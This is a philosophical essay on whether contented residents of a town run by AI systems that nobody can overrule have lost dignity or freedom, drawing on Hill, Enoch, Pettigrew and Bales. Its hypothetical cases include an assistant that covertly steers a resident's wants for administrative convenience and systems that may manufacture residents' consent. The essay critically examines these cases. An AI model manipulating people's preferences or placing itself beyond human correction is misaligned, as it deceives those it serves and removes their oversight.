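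None of them explains how to do the weighing, but before anyone needs to, the town's defenders have to show that the good clinics and safe streets depend on nobody being able to overrule the systems. If the systems could run the clinics just as well while the adults kept the right to overturn the systems' decisions, the residents would have lost their freedom for nothing. Voters might interfere so often that the queues came back, but the town has never given them that right, so its twenty good years are not evidence either way.

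### Looking the systems in the eye

Pettit also proposed a practical check for domination, the "eyeball test". Free citizens, rich or poor, can look one another in the eye without bowing and scraping. As Sparrow presents the test, it reveals whether people feel dominated and, assuming they usually have an accurate sense of their relationships, whether they really are.

Sparrow expects that people living under a superintelligence would take no comfort from looking into its security cameras. He says they would have a strong incentive to please it, much as dogs and cats please their owners to get fed. Some might fear that their luck would run out, and find it hard to plan their lives.

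But Clara would probably pass. She teases her assistant, complains to it about the buses, and has never known the systems to punish anybody for answering back. Her ease may come from healthy self-respect, but she may also have adapted, or her assistant may have put her at ease deliberately. Sparrow says that even people who were not afraid would know that they survived only because the machines let them. Clara might agree if asked, but she might go years without thinking about it. Ruth's granddaughter might not see why anyone would bring it up.

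The eyeball test therefore has much the same weakness as the yearly survey. It relies on people's feelings, and in the argument about the prisoner, being free was different from feeling free. An investigator could instead ask whether residents have good reason to be afraid or deferential, whatever they feel. But she would then have to find out who could stop the systems if they began acting against residents, and once she knew that, she would no longer need the eyeball test.

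As with the survey, she would learn more from a bad result than from a good one. If residents lowered their voices whenever an assistant was listening, that would be good evidence that they felt its power over them.

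## Whether contentment can answer a complaint about dignity

Ruth first answered her brother by saying that she is happy. How well this answers him depends on what he means by dignity. He may be worried about her living conditions, what has happened to her self-respect, or whether the AI systems treat her as someone with a standing of her own.

### Decent conditions

Suppose Ruth's husband now needs help to wash and dress in his care home. Her brother has read about homes where staff leave doors open and talk as if the residents weren't there, and he wonders whether this one is any better. Her husband says he has never felt humiliated there. This is fairly good evidence that he hasn't been, because humiliation, like the pain for which Sen made an exception, depends partly on how the treatment feels. The panel studies also suggest that people don't easily get used to poverty, so he would probably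 still mind if he were cold or short of food.

The husband's contentment is weaker evidence about things he can't notice. If a camera films him in the bath without his knowledge, he lacks privacy but isn't upset. If his last home was much worse, he may take rough handling for granted. The brother should therefore look around the place as well as listen to him. If what he sees agrees with the husband's account, he should drop this complaint, partly because the husband is content.

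### Hill's deferential wife

Thomas Hill's *Servility and self-respect* (1991, first published in 1973) describes an imaginary wife who is devoted to serving her husband. She buys the clothes he likes, invites the guests he wants and has sex whenever he is in the mood. When he gets a better job in another city, she moves with him and thinks the friends she leaves behind hardly matter. She is happy in this role. Hill was puzzled because something seems morally wrong with her attitude, yet if she sacrifices only her own interests, nobody else seems entitled to complain.

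Hill answers that the fault lies in how she regards her own standing. In a later essay, *Self-respect reconsidered*, he describes it as a failure to appreciate one's equal basic rights as a human being. She may not know she has these rights, or she may value them less than she should. He bases his argument against this attitude on Kant's remarks about respect for the moral law. Roughly, someone who respects the rules that give everybody equal rights must also respect her own rights.

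On this account, the actions of Hill's deferential wife are not servile in themselves. Another woman might buy the same clothes and move to the same city while knowing that she had an equal say in both decisions, and expecting her husband to move for her next time. She would be generous, and she might be exactly as happy as the deferential wife, so happiness doesn't distinguish them.

Ruth is in effect a ward, a person whose affairs a guardian runs. She knows that adults have a claim to a say in how they are governed and that she has no say, and she doesn't mind. She clearly doesn't have the first of Hill's faults, not knowing one's rights. It is hard to decide whether she has the second, because "less than she should" requires a standard, and Hill's brief definition doesn't supply one.

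What Ruth would accept in exchange for a vote gives some indication of whether she is servile. She thinks her husband's treatment is worth the loss, and a person could think that while valuing the vote highly. If she would also give it up for faster rubbish collection, that would look more like servility. If she expects reasons when the systems refuse her something, and is annoyed not to get them, she probably still thinks of herself as someone who is owed them.

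Plenty of free citizens never vote, and nobody calls them servile, but they keep the right and many would be furious to lose it. Ruth doesn't mind not having it, which is a stronger attitude and needs more explanation. I think a ward who knows her rights and doesn't mind may be perfectly self-respecting. She is servile if she doesn't mind because she thinks people like her have a weaker claim than others to be heard. Both wards would rate their contentment at 8, so the rating can't be used to tell them apart.

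Blaming the managers for a resident's lack of self-respect also requires evidence that the systems encouraged it. Hill was exploring whether people have duties to themselves, and a resident might have talked herself into servility.

### Being pleased and giving permission

The remaining sense of dignity is the status that every person has, however she feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that we may learn to respect some things regardless of how doing so would affect our lives. If people have this status, we can tell whether the systems respect it from what the systems do, and Ruth's mood is irrelevant.

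*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2024) gives an example of how someone can do wrong without making anyone worse off. While a woman is away from the restaurant table, her husband changes her order to something healthier. Even if she enjoys the meal, he has decided something that was hers to decide, and she can still object to that.

A better reply for Ruth is that she accepts the arrangement and has therefore waived the complaint. Consent can do this. A visitor does nothing wrong by taking home an ornament you gave him. But consent is an act, and a person can be content without having consented. A man who comes home to find that a stranger has let himself in and cleaned the kitchen may be delighted with the kitchen, but he never gave the stranger permission to enter.

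The yearly survey measures residents' satisfaction and includes no request for their permission, so an average score of 8 doesn't show that they have waived a complaint about dignity. Suppose the systems add a question about whether residents accept that nobody can overrule the systems, and 90 per cent tick "yes". That looks much more like consent, but the systems may have helped to produce the answer.

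### Enoch on preferences that come from injustice

David Enoch's *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020) gives a detailed account of when such a "yes" counts for less. Enoch thinks consent matters mainly because it is good for people to shape their own lives. He divides this good into sovereignty, which is having the last word on a matter, and nonalienation, which is living by one's own deep commitments. If a friend hides a weak-willed smoker's cigarettes, the smoker may live more in line with his commitments, but he loses some sovereignty.

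Enoch's main example is a woman in a strongly patriarchal community who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers this and wholeheartedly approves of her preference. Enoch does not think her approval makes the preference autonomous, and suggests that it may only indicate how deep the oppression goes. For him, the problem is that a social order that violates her rights caused the preference. He does not object to its content, since a woman in a more equal society might make the same sacrifice purely out of love. Acting on a preference caused by oppression does not make the woman the author of her life, and if she consents to something because of it, her consent may not have its usual force.

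He limits this claim to injustices that were done to her and that caused the preference in the right way. If a kidnapper locks a man in a room with a piano for years, and the man comes to love playing it, his love of the piano is his own, because the injustice is incidental to it. The strength of the effect also depends on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played.

Adapting one's preferences doesn't undermine consent when no injustice caused the change. Enoch imagines a teenager who wants to compose, finds that she lacks the talent, and comes to prefer philosophy. If she then tells a friend to take her instruments, he isn't stealing them. But if somebody had lied to her about her talent, her permission might not have its full force, even if the friend didn't know about the lie.

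To apply Enoch's test to Tomas, we need to know whether the refusals were unjust. If the town had four premises and forty would-be shopkeepers, and the systems chose fairly, then his case resembles the teenager's. If residents were entitled to a say in who got the shops, then an injustice led him to accept the systems' power. We therefore can't use the test to decide whether AI management is unjust, because we have to decide that before applying it.

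Richard Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, sees a deeper problem. He imagines a system, very much like the town, that gives people exactly the preferences it will go on to satisfy. Whether the system oppresses them depends partly on whether those preferences are adaptive in the bad way, but on Enoch's account, that depends on whether the system oppresses them. Pettigrew worries that there may be no fact of the matter.

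One way out of the circle is to find an injustice that doesn't depend on whether people's preferences are the bad kind. Ines's assistant secretly steered her to make administration easier, and that wronged her whether or not she likes beans. In Clara's case, the only candidate is the takeover itself. Ruth's brother thinks it was unjust to put people under a power they could not overrule, however satisfied they became. He can escape the circle by saying so, but then he can't expect Enoch's test to persuade anyone who disagrees with him about the takeover.

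Pettigrew also doubts that injustice always spoils the preferences it causes. His example is a gay man in a violently homophobic society who prefers to solve his own problems. He can't solve this problem alone, so he reluctantly joins a group of activists and comes to love working with them. Oppression caused his new preference, but it would be odd to call it any less his own.

In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Pettigrew suggests looking at how the pressure that shaped a preference worked and how much room it left for the person to make up her own mind. In his example, Holt never wanted children and has one only because of unjust pressure from a partner and from society. Caring for the child forces Holt to pay attention to it, and games that once seemed dull begin to seem like a way of growing close. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt now agrees to a second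 child, that consent is fully effective. He contrasts Holt with people who adopt a preference because any other would bring punishment, and with people who have only ever met one way of thinking about the question.

AI management can pass this test more easily than Enoch's. Clara has known self-rule and has since had five years to attend to comfort, so if nobody steered her, her "yes" may count for a good deal. Ruth's granddaughter has hardly met another way of thinking about government, so her "yes" counts for less. Ines attended closely to gardening, but her assistant did not let her make up her own mind, because it chose what she attended to and avoided the subject of the sea.

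### Four ways of agreeing

The residents might have agreed before the systems had influenced anyone, say by voting 7,000 to 3,000 to hand over control after an honest debate. This consent is the hardest to dismiss, because the systems didn't manufacture it. But Enoch points out that people consent to one thing rather than another, and that choosing the best of a bad set of options doesn't justify the set. If the alternative was another winter of power cuts, the voters agreed to AI management over power cuts, but not to having only those two choices.

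How much the voters had to know is disputed. Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither ignorance nor false belief makes a person's decision less autonomous. If he is right, a voter who misunderstood the proposal still decided for herself, but she did not necessarily agree to the parts she didn't know about. A patient who signs for an appendix operation has made her own decision, but she hasn't agreed to the removal of a kidney that the surgeon planned without telling her.

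The vote also becomes less representative over time. Suppose that twenty years later, a quarter of the original voters have died, in equal proportion on both sides, and 3,000 young people have come of age. The town then has 10,500 adults, of whom exactly half, 5,250, voted for the arrangement. Some of those may have changed their minds, but an irrevocable handover gives them no way to act on that.

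Consent *after* the shaping has the opposite strengths. Everyone alive can give it, and they know what life under the systems is like. But if the systems influenced people's wants in ways that wronged them, Enoch would discount their consent. He allows that a person can make such a preference her own. Perhaps she must understand what was wrong with how she came to have it and then endorse it, and her motive for endorsing it must not have the same defect. Ines could meet the first condition if somebody showed her the assistant's records. The second is harder to meet when the assistant has also influenced how she thinks.

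A generation born under AI management never agreed to it. A defender might say that they would have agreed if asked. Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, argues that what people would have consented to can make a moral difference. But in his later paper on false consciousness, he says that enforcing a policy on someone without her actual consent may infringe her sovereignty even if the policy suits her deepest commitments. So their hypothetical consent could show at most that the arrangement isn't alien to them. It couldn't give them final authority over any decision. The AI systems also helped form the commitments from which we would infer that consent.

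But nobody asked Ruth's brother whether he accepted his city's constitution, either. If being born under a government without agreeing to it were enough for a complaint, everyone would have one. His position is better than his great-niece's mainly because he and his neighbours can change the rules and he can move away without losing everything.

The remaining option is consent that people can withdraw. If the residents could take back control by a vote, their continued acceptance would be meaningful consent each year, and the objection about birth would be much weaker. But the arrangement would then no longer be AI management. A weaker version lets each person leave, but staying counts as consent only if people can leave without undue hardship. Enoch describes a woman who has an abstract right to leave her community but stays because using it would bring unjust hardship. Her staying doesn't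 justify that hardship.

A right to withdraw can also fail to protect people who would lose nothing by leaving, because it protects them from a manager only if the manager doesn't control whether they want to leave. Ines could always have left for the coast, but the assistant she would have been leaving removed her wish to go.

### Servants who want to serve

Philosophers have had nearly the same argument with the roles reversed. Bales considers future AI systems that matter morally for their own sake, are about as clever as people, and have been designed to want only to serve humans. They enjoy the work, never have to do anything immoral, and may leave whenever they like, though they never will. They have wanted this since they came into existence, so nobody has overwritten any earlier wishes. If contentment can ever answer a complaint about dignity, it should do so in this case.

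The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended the creation of such servants. One of his examples, as Bales reports it, is the labrador, which people bred to enjoy fetching, partly for human convenience. Few of us think this wronged the dogs. Petersen also discusses whether creating a servant could make it worse off, when it would otherwise never have existed. He ends by admitting he may be mistaken.

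Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object that the servants would lack self-respect. They focus on systems that would readily give up their existence to satisfy a trivial human wish, and so fail to recognise that they matter as much as the people they serve. Carl Shulman, in an interview that rgb quotes on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Schwitzgebel's story of an AI that is built to steer a probe into the sun for science and thinks the mission well worth dying for. Schwitzgebel is torn about grander sacrifices like this one, since a human astronaut who did the same might seem heroic.

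Bales extends the objection to servants who sacrifice nothing. One fault he finds is that all their desires derive from somebody else's. They vacuum because somebody wants a clean floor and cook because somebody wants to eat. Even Hill's wife has some wishes of her own. Bales thinks servants with only derived desires fail to respond to their own independent value, and that this is especially serious because the humans do not arrange their lives around the servants in return.

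The other fault is in how the servants came to want to serve. Everyone's desires have outside causes, so Bales has to explain which causes damage autonomy. He discusses a proposal by Alfred Mele, who imagined a dean hypnotising Beth, an easygoing student, to make her as industrious as her colleague Ann. The two women then have much the same desires, but only Ann's seem to be her own. On Mele's view, an outside influence is illegitimate if it compels a person to have a desire, and desires installed at creation count as compelled if the person can't shed them. Bales prefers to call an influence illegitimate when it shows disrespect for someone's agency, as makers do when they design a being's whole will to serve their own wants. He concludes that there is a strong, though not necessarily decisive, reason against making such servants.

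His answer about labradors is that they have simpler minds and many wishes that suit only themselves. He answers the point about non-existence by arguing that a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery do wrong, even if the child's life is better than no life.

### Accepting one case and rejecting the other

Anyone who is troubled by the town but not by willing servants, or the reverse, needs to explain why they treat the two cases differently.

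| View | Willing AI servants | Contented residents of the town |
|---|---|---|
| Only happiness matters | No objection | No objection |
| AI systems have no moral status | No objection | Objection possible |
| It is wrong to make someone live for another's wishes | Objection | No objection to Ruth's life |
| It is wrong to design someone's willingness for your own convenience | Objection | Objection in Ines's case |

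The second view is consistent only as long as its holder denies that AI systems matter morally. Bales stipulates that the servants do matter, so the holder would have to think again about them.

The third view is also consistent, and it may be the best hope for someone who likes the town but dislikes the servants. The systems do the work, and the residents spend their lives singing in choirs, growing beans and visiting their grandchildren rather than satisfying the systems. This defence works well for Ruth, whose wants are her own, but badly for Ines, whose assistant picked her new wants partly because they made her easier to look after.

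Someone could also defend the servants by arguing that they had no earlier wishes to overwrite. She could then condemn what the assistant did to Ines, whose position is much like Beth's. She would find it harder to object to the upbringing of Ruth's granddaughter, who, like the servants, has no earlier self to appeal to.

The source of contentment matters for both the servants and the residents, or for neither. So nobody can consistently say that the servants have no complaint *because* they are content, but that equally content residents do have one. Nor can anyone consistently trust the residents' contentment while dismissing the servants' as programming.

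Shulman's distinction between creating a desire and satisfying one that already exists helps with both. A sheepdog loves herding, and it would be cruel to stop it, so any objection must be to breeding a dog that needs to herd, not to letting it herd. Similarly, it may be right to leave Ines among her beans even if her assistant should not have put her there.

### The hedonist's reply

Lucius Caviola, whom rgb also quotes, notes that some versions of utilitarianism would justify keeping happy AI servants captive. A hedonist can make the same argument about the residents. She argues that a complaint requires someone who is worse off, and she can't find anyone in this town who is. Ruth and Ines enjoy their days, and the only person upset, Ruth's brother, could go home.

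She can also explain why so many people feel otherwise. Claims that subordinates are content have usually been false and have usually suited whoever made them, as Douglass's readers know. People have sensibly learned to distrust such claims, and on her view this habit makes them mistakenly feel that something is wrong even in an imaginary case where the contentment is real.

This is a serious position, and no experiment will refute it. Bales would cite the restaurant, or a broken promise that harms nobody, as evidence that people can wrong each other without making anyone worse off. The hedonist will answer that such acts usually do cause harm, and that a harmless one would not be wrong. She must also say that the assistant did Ines no wrong if growing beans is as pleasant as living by the sea, and did her a favour if it is slightly more pleasant. Most people will reject that conclusion,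 but a consistent hedonist can accept it.

Her reply is not quite what Ruth's defenders want, though. The hedonist doesn't believe that people have a status that grounds claims regardless of how they feel, so even if everyone in the town were miserable, she would reject the brother's complaint about status and complain about the misery instead. Her argument against dignity as status doesn't depend on whether people are content. Contentment matters only because it removes the one sort of complaint she recognises.

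### Overruling contented people

Another reply is that Ruth's brother is open to the same complaint. Ruth is an adult who has thought about her life and is satisfied with it. If he says that her acceptance doesn't count because of how she came by it, he is treating her as less than a competent adult, which is what he accuses the systems of doing. If he then helps dismantle the arrangement against the wishes of nine residents in ten, he will impose his own idea of a dignified life on people who never asked for it. Clara would lose the comfort she has built her days around.

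Enoch says that telling a woman she doesn't know her own mind can be an attack on her sovereignty, even when her preference is adaptive. He also thinks that taking away someone's best available option, without addressing the injustice that left her so few, insults someone who has already been wronged. And he warns that outsiders often can't tell whether a woman's choice comes from adaptation or is a sensible response to poor options.

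He doesn't accept that the diagnosis itself is an insult, because the fault lies in her situation or in the people who put her there, and she remains a responsible agent. But he admits his view has a consequence that sounds dangerous. If injustice shaped a choice, the usual reason for leaving it alone, respect for the person's autonomy, weakens and may disappear. He adds that this is never by itself a reason to interfere, and that there may be many other reasons not to.

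The charge of disrespect is therefore a strong objection to some things Ruth's brother might do, such as taking her to the city against her will or treating her as a fool at dinner. It barely applies to his complaint about what the systems do, because he can press that complaint without forbidding her anything. If he asks that residents get the power to overrule the systems, they can still accept every decision.

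Some residents may reply that they don't want the power. They may fear that their neighbours will use it badly and bring back the queues, or they may be glad that the question is settled. Giving them the power would override a real preference. I think this is the most awkward case for the brother, because he can't claim that nobody loses anything by his remedy. His best answer is that Ruth can decline a say only for herself, and the next resident may want one.

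In any case, the systems' defenders can't easily object that it is disrespectful to overrule competent adults about their own lives, because the systems did this to Tomas four times.

### Whether dignity is only a taste

The most unsettling reply is that people want dignity only until they have lived in the town long enough. Ruth's brother minds on her behalf because he grew up where people vote. If he moved in next door to her, he would grumble for a year or two and then stop, and in time he might be as puzzled by his old objection as the granddaughter is now. On this view, the disagreement is between people who have adapted and people who haven't, and neither group has special authority.

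Shulman's remarks about AI servants support a version of this. He suspects that Schwitzgebel's insistence on dignity for AI systems is too parochial. Humans evolved to care about status and to value their own lives very highly, he says, and then turned these concerns into moral principles they apply to every other creature. But solitary animals would have no interest in social status, and sterile insects readily sacrifice themselves for their relatives.

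The suspicion is reasonable when the beings might have a quite different nature, but it is weaker when they are humans, who have the nature that Shulman describes. He also thinks people need more than consent, because consent is so easy to manufacture. If a company gave its AI a vote but had programmed it to vote as the company wished, the vote would give the AI no real say and would increase the company's power. The same problem applies to the extra survey question in the town.

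Another problem with the evolutionary explanation is that humans also evolved to dislike pain and enjoy comfort. If that kind of history discredits the value of the vote, it also discredits the value of the clinics and the warm flats. Bales considers a similar doubt about his own argument, that autonomy may matter only because of some quirk of human psychology or culture. He thinks it more likely that a certain kind of agency calls for respect wherever it occurs, but he doesn't claim to be certain.

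The prediction about the brother may well be correct. But people under a power like this one would lose interest in having a say whether or not they were entitled to it, so their loss of interest isn't evidence about the entitlement. The brother's present indignation isn't evidence for it either, since his upbringing would have made him indignant in both cases. He needs reasons that don't rest on how strongly he feels, such as that adults are owed an explanation of decisions about their lives and some way to reject bad decisions. Five comfortable years in the town might change his opinion of those reasons, but wouldn't make them any better or worse.
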